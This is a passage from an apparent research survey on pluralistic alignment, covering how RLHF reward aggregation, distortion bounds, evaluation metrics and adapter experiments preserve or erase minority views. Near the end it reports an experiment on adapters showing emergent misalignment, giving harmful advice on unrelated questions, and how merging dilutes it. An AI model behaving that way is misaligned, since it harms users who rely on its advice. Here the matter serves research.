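The usual way to train a model on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a reward model learns to predict people's choices and the language model learns to earn high rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues analysed what one reward does when the people come from groups with different preferences. If p_u is the probability that a member of group u prefers one answer to another, and η_u is the group's share of the data, then fitting one reward recovers the average

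p = Σ η_u · p_u

In other words, the training applies linear pooling to people's preferences before the language model learns anything from them.

Their theorem sets a minimum for the gap between the score that group u would give its own ideal model and the score it gives the single-reward model. The gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η_u), where ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from the others' and η_u is the group's share of the data. With two groups, the minimum gap is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the data as for one with 90%. The proof sketch in the main text seems to give the square of ε(1 − η_u), so the exact rate is uncertain, but the bound grows as the group shrinks either way.

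The theorem shows that one reward can't give every group its ideal model if the reward is a linear function of fixed features and ε is positive. It doesn't show how large the loss is in practice, because the constant could be tiny. MaxMin-RLHF produces one model for everyone, so it can't give each group its ideal either.

The experiments give a better idea of the size of the loss. The team simulated users with GPT-4 and trained one reward model on choices from two groups, mixed in different proportions. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

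| Majority to minority users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only 2:1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than guessing.

For the worst-off rule, the team first sorted users into groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicted that user's choices, retraining the reward models, and repeating. They then trained the language model, at each step, on the reward of whichever group currently scored it lowest. With the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model in 57.5% of comparisons on the majority's criterion and 60.0% on the minority's. Training on a single reward, with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, gave 55.1% and 45.1%.

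These gains left the majority no worse off, perhaps because the groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a review can be both. Wishes conflict when groups disagree about whether to tell the family or the patient first.

### Matching a spread of preferences with a few rewards

The worst-off rule still requires dividing people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training several reward models directly on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. In the paper, a weighted set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the models that favour one answer have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 30% of annotators prefer B to A,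 reward models with 30% of the weight should also favour B.

A set of reward models with an average squared error of ε provably needs only on the order of 1/ε models, however many annotators there are. The proof shows that such a set exists but doesn't give a fast way to find it, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt. The proof also relies on the assumption that every annotator has consistent preferences that some available reward function can express.

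Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, using Llama 3 8B, two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model that must pick one answer from each pair. Gains tapered off at around six models. A single model of this kind is easy to beat on divided questions, because if people split 70 to 30, always siding with the majority gives a squared error of 0.09. The team also checked the variety of the reward models by having them rank sampled answers, without training a full language model on each.

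Pairwise calibration doesn't rule out blending. Suppose half of a population ranks the doctor's options as A, C, B and the other half as B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody puts C, hospital policy, first. If people instead chose among the six possible rankings at random, every pair would also split evenly, but a third of them would put hospital policy first. A reward set that copied this second population would be perfectly calibrated to the first, yet it would show a third of people favouring a compromise that nobody in the first population puts first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the same pairwise data fit infinitely many mixtures of people. Their reward models therefore needn't correspond to real communities.

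### How strongly people feel

A comparison records which answer a person prefers and says little about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured what this costs. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained model achieves, in the worst case. Each person values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses answer a over answer b with probability

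1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

where u gives the person's values and β sets how reliably choices follow them. With one comparison per person, even an unlimited number of people can't bring the worst-case distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5 this limit is 2.53, so on some populations a method may achieve only 39% of the best average value. Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes, reaches this limit. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high, and it can grow exponentially with β when the model must stay close to its starting point.

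Distortion can hurt a minority with strong feelings. Suppose the 70% majority values "patient first" at 0.6 and "family first" at 0.5, while the minority values them at 0 and 1. The average value is 0.42 for "patient first" and 0.65 for "family first". If people always choose the option they value more, "patient first" wins with 70% of the votes. If β, which sets how consistently people choose that option, is 5, the majority's weak preference makes its choices nearly random. "Patient first" then gets only 44%, and "family first" wins. The limit on distortion gets worse as β rises because less random choices reveal less about how much people care.

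But a method with no distortion can still remove a minority view. With the values in the first table, always telling the patient first (A) gives an average of 0.7, the highest possible, so such a method would never give the family-first answer. Nash learning would also choose A every time, because A beats each alternative by 70 to 30. Gölz and colleagues' results protect the average across people, which can be high even when a minority does badly.

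The worst-off rule requires more information than average preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain in a 2026 survey that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person can be enough under mild conditions.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop the requirement that everyone gets the same mixture of answers. In their example, two equally common types of user want opposite answers. Any fixed mixture achieves an average value of 0.5, while a system that recognises the types achieves 1. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per person and extends Gölz and colleagues' limit to every named group at once, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, the group's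 distortion approaches 1, the ideal.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the highest distortion for any group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The guarantee depends on the number of sampled users in each group, so the total sample must be fourteen times as large to give the same guarantee to a group with 5% of the population as to one with 70%. The developer must name the groups in advance, and the system must identify who belongs to each, so it has the same risks of misidentification and stereotyping as routers.

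### Whose feedback to collect

Ding and colleagues apply weights before training, when developers decide whom to ask. A language model predicts most people's preferences, and people supply real answers for a limited number of comparisons. The method chooses these comparisons to maximise Σ w_i · h(U_i), where U_i is the accuracy of the training labels for person i and w_i is that person's weight. The function h can make gains for poorly represented people count for more, and a parameter ρ controls how much more. At ρ = 1, the method maximises a weighted average. As ρ becomes very negative, it maximises the accuracy for the worst-represented person. Developers can therefore use the same formula to give a group extra weight, through w_i, or to prioritise the worst-represented people, through ρ.

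Maximising the unweighted average can provably leave a group with arbitrarily poor labels, even when the budget would cover everyone's minimum needs. If the groups don't overlap and all the minimum needs can be met together, some set of weights provably meets them. Both proofs concern label accuracy, and the weights that work depend on information that developers have to estimate.

With real answers for 20% of the comparisons, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the simulated users raised that group's label accuracy by 9 to 10 points. The group received more than a third of the budget, and accuracy fell on average and for the worst-represented users. Changing ρ to −5 restored some of the accuracy that other users had lost. But after the team trained language models on the labels, each accuracy measure varied by at most 0.13 points across four weightings in the two collections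 where they compared them. A real minority with distinctive views might show a larger effect, because the favoured group here was a random selection of synthetic profiles.

Developers also lose minority judgments when they reduce several raters' answers to a majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Training that kept the raters' disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes (for example, by about 15 points instead of 10). A five-point scale also reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale.

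Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so a majority vote can depend on who is on the panel. The disagreement may have helped because it showed the model which responses offend some people but not most. Dissenting ratings would then be useful for a goal that most people share. The result doesn't show that the trained models express the dissenters' values.

### Should a system keep every minority view?

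Some decisions need a single action, such as a hospital's choice of one practice for every ward. The objection is sound for such decisions, but the designer still has to choose between the majority's favourite and the best result for the worst-off, which differ in the hospital's case. The system can also show the rejected answer and its reasons beside the recommendation. Many requests that look like collective decisions are individual ones. A family asking for advice needs an answer that suits that family, and giving it needn't leave another family worse off.

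Another objection is that some views don't deserve amplification. Equal weights, extra weight and the worst-off rule can all give a small extremist group far more influence than its share of the population would. Halpern and colleagues' 2025 paper partly answers this by proving that developers can remove reward models far from the mainstream with only a limited loss of calibration. For a parameter β of at least 2 (unrelated to the β in the distortion results), a reward model counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with the population is more than β times the lowest achievable rate, plus an allowance for calibration error. Together, the outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight.

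This test measures unpopularity and cannot detect harm. Suppose the only choice is whether to tell the patient or the family first, and the reward models are perfectly calibrated. The patient-first reward disagrees with 30% of people and the family-first reward with 70%. At β = 2, the limit on disagreement is 60%, so the test labels the family-first view an outlier. A view held by 10% would be an outlier at any β below 9. It would be better to exclude views for stated reasons, such as incitement to violence, and to apply the same standard to views that most people hold.

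The last objection is that describing opinion differs from acting on it. The fact that 30% of people would tell the family first doesn't establish what a doctor ought to do. Halpern and colleagues themselves write in the 2025 paper that, on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer and they don't want a model to mirror the population. They add that apparently neutral answers can contain hidden bias, and that too many refusals make a system less useful.

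The distinction is a good reason to separate systems that report opinion from systems that give advice. The designer of an advice system still can't avoid choosing how much weight each view gets, because training a model on a single reward already sets those weights.

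## Which measurements show that a minority view survived?

The usual way to check whether a system meets its designer's target is to average a score over many questions or people. That average can look excellent even when one community's view has disappeared. Two small examples from Wu and Bodhwani show how this can happen.

### Two good scores that hide a loss

Both examples use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

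TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If two groups of equal size choose the first answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model gives each group the other's answers, the distance is 0.6 for each group but zero for the two groups together.

Adding questions or respondents won't expose this error if the evaluator looks only at the total. The evaluator has to compare the model's predictions for each group with that group's own answers, then decide how to average the results. Suppose a model is wrong by 0.6 for a community that makes up 5% of respondents and perfect for a second group containing everyone else. The average error is 0.03 per respondent and 0.3 per group, and the error for the worst-served group is 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani say that none of these measures is right for every purpose,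 but only the last two would reveal the problem here.

In the second example, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% another and 10% a third, but the model never gives the third. The table also includes a model that gives all three answers and has the same total variation distance from the group's answers.

| | People | Model that loses an answer | Model that keeps all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
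| Second answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (natural logarithms) | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The Jensen–Shannon distance penalises the lost answer more heavily. But a distance of 0.20 is still better than the averages of 0.27 to 0.29 that Demographic Pluralism achieved on country surveys, so a system that lost an answer this way on every question would look like an improvement.

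For the distributional target, an evaluator therefore needs an overall distance and a separate check on the less common answers. TailJSD, described earlier, is one such check, but it ignores the total probability of the minority answers. A simpler check is to divide the model's share of each answer by the share of people who chose it. For the model that loses an answer, these ratios are 1, 1.5 and 0, and the 0 marks the lost answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the people's answers from the model's also detects a complete loss, because it becomes infinite when the model never gives an answer that some people choose. It is less useful for averaging over questions, since a single lost answer makes the average infinite.

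### Flattened and exaggerated differences

A system can also be close to each group's answers and still shrink the differences between the groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure this for countries. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, counting every country equally, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence of each country from that average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence, CD. They then compare the simulated answers with the human ones:

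CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers

A CDP below 100% means the simulation has flattened the differences between groups, and a CDP above 100% means it has exaggerated them, which is called caricature. The measure works for communities as well as countries. If a system answers the doctor's question from the linear pool with population weights, it matches the whole population exactly, but every family gets the same distribution, so the CDP is 0%.

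Ordinary measures of the distance between model and human answers barely change when differences between countries shrink. In a controlled test, Chae and colleagues moved each country's real answers to six World Values Survey questions 20% of the way towards the average. This left 62% of the divergence between countries, as expected if divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the differences (0.8² is 0.64). Yet the resulting error was only 0.5% of the median error that language models made on those questions. Making all six countries identical produced an error of 9.3% of that median. Current models' other errors are so large that even a complete loss of national differences hardly affects the score.

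They then simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models and three ways of describing the respondents. The results for Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey questions are typical.

| Description of the respondent | Divergence from survey answers | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| One-line personas expanded into profiles | 0.123 | 61% |
| Profiles drawn from a fixed list of attributes | 0.085 | 27% |

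The method with the lowest divergence from the human answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey also had the strongest flattening in all eight, with a CDP of 14% to 59%. This may be partly because it drew personality and beliefs without regard to the country. Naming only the country produced a CDP of 184% to 501%.

CDP isn't enough to judge quality by itself. Gemma-3-4B reached 99% with one method even though its divergence from the survey was 0.331, far worse than any figure in the table. The measure also ignores direction, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. In the swapped-groups example, the total variation distance for the whole population is zero and the CDP is 100%, so a system could pass both tests while giving each community the other's view. An evaluator who also compares the system's output for each group with that group's own answers would catch the swap.

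### Moving towards a group's real answers

For steerable pluralism, an evaluator might ask the system to take a community's perspective and see whether the answers change. That shows only that the system responds to the request. Wu and Bodhwani's measure asks whether the answers move closer to what the group's members really say:

gain = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

Here P₀ is the distribution of the system's answers without the request, P₁ is the distribution with the request, H is the distribution of answers from people in the group, and D is any distance between distributions.

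Suppose a system normally answers the doctor's question with the population's shares, and a relative asks for the minority community's view. The community's shares are 1% for patient first, 80% for family first and 19% for hospital policy, so the total variation distance between the system's normal answer and the community's view is 0.553. The table shows three possible responses to the relative.

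| Answers after the request | Change from the usual answers | Distance to the community | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% patient, 80% family, 19% policy | 0.553 | 0 | 0.553 |
| Always family first | 0.753 | 0.20 | 0.353 |
| Always hospital policy | 0.810 | 0.81 | −0.257 |

The system that switches to hospital policy changes its answers the most and moves away from the community. The system that always says "family first" makes a sizable gain but leaves out the fifth of the community's answers that favour something else. An evaluator should therefore report the remaining distance from the community alongside the gain.

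The human answers must come from the group itself, because a community model may misrepresent its community. Other models' descriptions of the group are no better as a reference. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a model prompted with a demographic identity more often reflects outsiders' ideas of the group than what members say about themselves. The problem is worst for marginalised identities.

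Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which the groups agree. If 99% of both communities say that a doctor must not sell a diagnosis to a newspaper, and the system drops to 80% when asked for the minority's view, the gain is −0.19 because the system has produced a difference that doesn't exist between the groups. The gain should also hold when the evaluator rewords the request, because the system may be reacting to a single word. When the request names a value or a role instead of a group, there may be no survey distribution, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as judgments from people who hold the value.

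### Covering views that people hold

For the Overton target, the evaluator compares two sets, the views in the system's answer (M) and the views that people support (H):

coverage = number of views in both M and H / number of views in H

validity = number of views in both M and H / number of views in M

Validity is the share of a system's offered views that people support, so it falls when a system tries to raise its coverage by adding views nobody holds. Suppose people support the three answers to the doctor's question. The system offers two of them, patient first and hospital policy, along with a coin toss and a decision by the hospital's lawyers, which nobody supports. Coverage is then two thirds and validity is one half. The evaluator also has to merge paraphrases, or four wordings of "tell the patient" would count as four valid views.

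OvertonBench tests coverage with people instead of a list of values. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each one three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated on a five-point scale how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, averaged over the questions.

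The models, all released between late 2024 and mid-2025, averaged 0.39. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters raised the average to 0.48. A system that covered just the largest viewpoint on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. The models therefore often failed to represent the majority too, so low scores aren't evidence that they neglect minorities in particular.

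Weighting the score by group size can largely hide the loss of a minority view. In an example on the project's website for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, 60 people answered a question about carbon emissions and fell into groups of 49, 8 and 3. An answer that represents only the group of 49 scores 0.33 without weights and 0.82 with them. An answer that represents only the group of three also scores 0.33 without weights, but 0.05 with them. Neither score shows which groups are missing, so an evaluator concerned about a particular community needs to check that group's result.

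Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated coverage across all eight models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any model represents it. The score rises to 0.687, but a reader would have to see all eight responses to get that coverage. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were missing from every response, so no rule that chooses among the responses could recover them.

How neutral a model seems is a poor measure of its coverage. On the 15 questions that OvertonBench shares with a study of political slant, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but there is a plausible explanation. When a system blends two views, its centrist answer can seem neutral to everyone without representing either view.

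### Counting opinions in real discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) collects views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions and groups those with the same meaning. A language model then judges whether an answer contains each group's opinion. PluralEval reports coverage as recall and validity as precision.

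Coverage fell when the user stated a belief, mainly because the models suppressed opposing views. A majority user who mentions an opinion before asking the doctor's question may therefore hear less about the family-first view than one who asks neutrally, and a test with only neutral questions would miss this drop. The models also became worse at judging how popular opinions were. In one check on the personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time, but only 71.2% when the prompt stated a belief.

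In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that part of the test counts the views across several generated answers, but a user reads only one. This matters because a combined system that draws one-line answers at random from its components would cover every view over enough attempts. Another reviewer asked for proof that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that annotators would need to know all the crowd's opinions to judge this, and left the question for future work.

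Splitting comments into single opinions loses information, because a person's view is often a combination of points. For example, an answer to the doctor's question could mention a patient's right to know and a family's duty to protect without stating the position of someone who accepts the right but thinks the duty outweighs it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) counts both the single points in book reviews and the combinations that reviewers make.

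### Text with no list of views

Stories and free-form advice have no answer options, and a list of views may leave out what makes them differ. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid lists by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a point in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They collect human texts and set a radius ε, the median distance from a human text to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. Two shares follow:

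model coverage = share of human texts with at least one model text within ε

in-boundary rate = share of model texts with at least one human text within ε

These correspond to coverage and validity. The benchmark replaces the model's texts with a second group of human texts of the same size.

The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, name ten unrelated words and write short Harry Potter fan fiction. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produced the answers at two temperatures.

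| | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model coverage, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Model coverage, temperature 1 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Human coverage | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, temperature 1 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |

In Yang and colleagues' tests, nearly everything the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but the models' texts covered only about half of the range of human writing. Coverage was lowest for unusual human texts, those far from the centre of the distribution. Each model added to the pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the full pool still covered less than the human sample, even though it contained more texts. General-purpose models seem to overlap too much for a combination of them to cover the unusual texts. Models trained on different communities might do better, but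 Yang and colleagues did not test any.

None of the tasks concerns values, and the fan fiction comparison uses complete short stories from models but excerpts from human writing, which explains some of the gap. Coverage is also an average, so it can hide the loss of a minority view. If 5% of human texts express a minority view and a system covers only the other 95%, its coverage is 0.95, higher than the human benchmark of 0.89. An evaluator therefore has to read the texts that the system missed, as Yang and colleagues did. In one fan fiction comparison, those texts more often introduced characters from outside the Harry Potter books and used sentence fragments.

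Closeness in the embedding space is also a rough guide to agreement. Two people and two language models examined 600 pairs of neighbouring texts. For rope uses, they called 77% of the pairs within the radius clearly similar, compared with 23% of those outside it. For fan fiction themes, the figures were 52% and 32%. Arguments about telling a patient or a family use similar vocabulary, so texts that recommend opposite actions could easily fall within the radius.

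### Where the numbers go wrong

Small survey samples make the human answers uncertain. If 10% of a community hold a view and a survey reached 20 of its members, there is a 12% chance that none of the 20 holds it, and a system that gives the view its proper share would then be penalized for being accurate. Even a perfect model has a positive distance from a small sample. For example, on a question that splits a community evenly, the answers of 25 respondents differ from the true split by about 0.08 on average. OvertonBench's groups of three have the same problem, since ratings of 5, 4 and 3 meet the threshold but would miss it if any one rating were a point lower.

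Statisticians often stabilize estimates for small groups by partial pooling, which pulls those estimates towards the figures for the larger population. Wu and Bodhwani accept this if researchers state their assumptions. Pooling is especially risky for minority views, because it moves the reference estimate towards the majority and makes a system that has averaged the minority away look more accurate than it is.

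An evaluator's choice of first-word probabilities, sampled answers or reported percentages can also affect the result. As Yang and colleagues recount, Meister and colleagues found in 2025 that models are generally more accurate when they report a population's opinions as percentages than when they reproduce the opinions in sampled answers. A system could therefore state correctly that 30% of people would tell the family first, yet almost never give that answer itself. An evaluator should measure what users will see, which for an advice system is the full text at its normal temperature.

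A system can match the population's figure by accident because of answer order. Suppose it chooses "family first" 40% of the time when that option comes first and 10% when it comes last. The average over the two orders is 25%, close to the population's 24.7%, but the system is responding to the order of the options. Reporting each order separately would reveal this. Order can also affect human respondents, so the evaluator needs to know how the survey presented the options.

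Automated judges are the hardest source of error to correct because they are least reliable on minority views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating from that person's written opinion and a few example ratings. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, which makes the judge useful for ordering models, but it could order them correctly and still misread the same small group every time. Fu and colleagues used a judge in this way to score newly trained models on the benchmark, so those scores are predictions of how the original participants would have rated the models.

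Mundada and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 100 pairs of an answer and an opinion, and it agreed with them 80% of the time. Most disagreements occurred because the judge was too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. If the judge accepted half of the pairs and all its errors were lenient, 20 of its 50 matches were false. The team argues that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to all of them. That defence is weaker when one system preserves a view and another dilutes it, because a lenient judge gives both the same credit. For example, it would count "Some stress the family's role" as the family-first view.

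*PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found related failures in leading models. They overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against it. An automated judge that misreads concessions could take "the family's wishes matter, but the patient must hear first" as support for telling the family first. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, especially on views the judge is unlikely to know well. For a small community, its own members are best placed to do this because they can tell whether an answer states their view or only mentions it.

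## Which experiments can tell preserving from averaging?

A measurement may show that a system puts the family first in 8.4% of its answers when 24.7% of the population would, but not why. The minority component may never have learned the view, the combination rule may have reduced the view's weight, or the model that writes the final answer may have softened it. To find the cause, a team has to know which views each component expressed before they were combined, and then change one part of the system at a time. A small team could do this with an open model of about eight billion parameters, a few LoRA adapters and about 120 questions.

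### Components with known values

The team can choose the values itself. It writes questions with three answers, one for each of two outlooks and one compromise, and trains each component on answers in fixed proportions, such as 80%, 1% and 19%. It can then calculate the right share of each answer for any combination. The team could also use survey microdata, the answers of individual respondents. These record real opinions, but a small community's answers carry a large sampling error, and the base model may already have been trained on the published results. It makes sense to start with chosen values, because any gap between target and result must then come from the system. Microdata can then show whether the finding holds for real communities.

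In *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026) planted the values of 16 countries in Llama 3.1 8B, using an adapter for each country. They took six traits, such as trust and patience, from a survey of economic preferences and used only the sign of each country's score. They trained the adapters on 658 pairs of responses to invented scenarios, with one response in each pair showing more of a trait than the other. The sign of the country's score determined which response its adapter learned to prefer. The United States scored zero or above on every trait and Mexico scored below zero on every trait, so their adapters learned opposite preferences from the same text. Other experiments that plant values could use the same reversal, so that the values are the only intended difference between two components.

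On pairs kept out of training, the adapters gave the planted answer the higher probability 81.9% of the time. Trust also carried over to new survey questions, where the adapters' ranking of the countries correlated at 0.74 with the original scores. But the adapters' answers were no closer than the base model's to those of real respondents. Their total variation distance from the survey was 0.487, compared with 0.462 for the base model and 0.369 for the base model when the prompt named the country. The researchers treat these comparisons as descriptive because they couldn't confirm that all the runs used identical settings. Still, an adapter can evidently learn its planted value without answering like the people it represents.

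Planted values can also make the test too easy. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), which planted preferences in invented groups of unequal size, notes that groups are typically easier to learn when their answers lie far apart. The test should therefore include some mild disagreements as well as stark ones.

### Testing each component alone

Before combining the components, the team should ask each one every test question separately, in the same format that the combined system will use. Suppose training only partly worked, and the minority component gives the family-first answer 40% of the time instead of 80%. A linear pool with a weight of 0.3 on this component and 0.7 on the other would then give that answer 12.7% of the time instead of the planned 24.7%. The whole shortfall comes from the component's training, but it could be mistaken for heavy dilution by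 the pool. The team should therefore judge the combination rule against the shares measured for each component, not the planned shares.

*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) shows how much a faulty component can distort a result. Merging four sound adapters in Llama 3.1 8B cut accuracy on a school mathematics test by 10.5 points, from about 71% to 60%. When the set included a defective adapter, accuracy fell by 21.7 points. A team that hadn't checked the adapters first would have blamed merging for the whole drop. These adapters were trained for skills rather than values, but a poorly trained community model could distort results in the same way.

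### The same questions for every rule

Half of the 120 questions should be conflict questions and half consensus questions, and the team should test every combination rule on all of them. For multiple-choice questions, the team can store each component's probabilities and calculate the pools and votes for any weights without running the models again, as Wu and colleagues did when they applied three weightings to the same predictions. Merging, routing, summarising and debating require new runs. The team also needs some longer written answers, because one-letter answers can't show the mixtures that word-by-word averaging produces.

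The consensus questions show whether a rule has simply damaged the model. If both components give the shared answer 99% of the time but the merged model gives it 85% of the time, the merge has weakened behavior the components agreed on, and the same damage probably explains part of any loss on the conflict questions.

A minority view may also survive because the base model already favours it, since discussion tends to pull agents back towards the base model's leanings. To test for this, researchers can train a second set of components with the majority and minority outlooks swapped, as in the American and Mexican adapters. If the family-first view survives as the minority but the patient-first view doesn't, the base model's leanings are probably the cause.

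### Four comparison conditions

The team needs to test the base model, a prompted model and a placebo, as well as each component alone. The base model shows how often the minority answer appears with no special training. If that is already 20%, a combined share of 24.7% is weak evidence of an effect from the minority component.

The prompted control is one model whose prompt describes both outlooks, the reasons for them and the share of people who hold each. If it does as well as the combination, the separate training has added nothing. The comparison is fair only if the prompt contains the same information as the training. Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues compared adapters trained on six traits with a prompt that gave only the country's name, and they acknowledge that a fair control would need a prompt with the same trait information. Such a prompt is easy to write when the values are planted.

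A placebo component has the same size and training as the minority component but learns from neutral text. Any change that still occurs when it replaces the minority component comes from adding a component, whatever it learned. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used two kinds of placebo, an adapter filled with random numbers and a harmless one trained on an unrelated task. In their main tests, they scaled each placebo's changes to match the size of the changes it would dilute.

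Text that looks neutral may still teach a model an outlook. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) trained models on material about economics, music and food safety and measured how far their answers to 400 prompts shifted on a left–right scale. In Gemma 3 12B, the datasets on classical music moved the answers to the right, and those on popular music to the left. A placebo therefore needs its own test on the conflict questions, and the random adapter is a useful second check.

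Debate experiments need one more control, because an agent may change its answer without any pressure from others, and that change could be miscounted as conformity. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had GPT-4o agents reconsider their answers before they saw any peer's response. In 29.3% of the cases where an agent kept its answer, it then switched to a peer's answer after seeing only that peer's position.

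### Five interventions and what they predict

In the strictest version of the doctor's case, a system should match the population's shares and also give each family its own community's answers. A system that succeeds gives the family-first answer (B) to minority families 80% of the time and to majority families 1% of the time, or 24.7% overall. In the misplaced case, the total is also 24.7%, but both kinds of family get B equally often.

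| Change | Preserved | Diluted | Blended | Misplaced | Pair it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minority component's weight in steps | B rises in a straight line | B lies below the line at low weights and A takes the difference | C peaks in the middle of the range | B's total rises in a straight line | Preserved and misplaced |
| Remove the minority component | B falls from 24.7% to 1% | B falls to 1% from a lower level | C falls and A rises | B falls from 24.7% to 1% | Preserved and misplaced |
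| Duplicate the majority component | B falls about as much as its weight | B falls by a larger proportion than its weight | C falls and A rises | B's total falls about as much as its weight | Preserved and misplaced |
| Change only the context cue | B goes from 1% to 80% | B rises from 1% but stays well below 80% | C stays high in both versions | B is 24.7% in both versions | Diluted and partly misplaced |
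| Replace the model that writes the joint answer | All shares stay the same | B's share depends on the writer | C's share depends on the writer | B's total stays the same, but the group named may change | Preserved and a loss before the writing stage |

Raising the weight and changing the cue are together enough to identify all four outcomes. The other three changes mainly help find the cause. The outcomes can occur together, as dilution and blending do in logarithmic pooling.

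### Raising the weight in steps

A single share may not be enough to identify the pooling rule. Logarithmic pooling gives the family-first answer 8.4% of the time when the minority component has a weight of 0.3, but so does linear pooling when the weight is 0.09. Measuring the share at several weights can distinguish the rules because the share follows a different curve under each.

| Weight of the minority component | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
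|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, family first | 8.9% | 24.7% | 40.5% | 56.3% | 72.1% |
| Linear pool at temperature 0.5, family first | 1.4% | 14.7% | 45.0% | 76.5% | 92.2% |
| Logarithmic pool, family first | 2.1% | 8.4% | 24.2% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| Logarithmic pool, hospital policy | 26.3% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 43.0% | 26.3% |

The low-temperature pool follows an S-shaped curve because it amplifies whichever side is ahead. Hospital policy stays at 19% in the plain linear pool and never exceeds 10% in the low-temperature one, so a hump in its share is a sign of blending. If a system has no numerical weights, the team can instead add agents that hold the minority view to a debate, or lower the score at which a router selects the minority component.

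Zhou and Rodolà ran the closest existing test. They used public adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical or financial advice. Such adapters also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged one of these adapters with a partner at increasing weights and measured how much of the broad misbehaviour remained.

| Weight of the partner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
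|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, partner with the same misbehaviour | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
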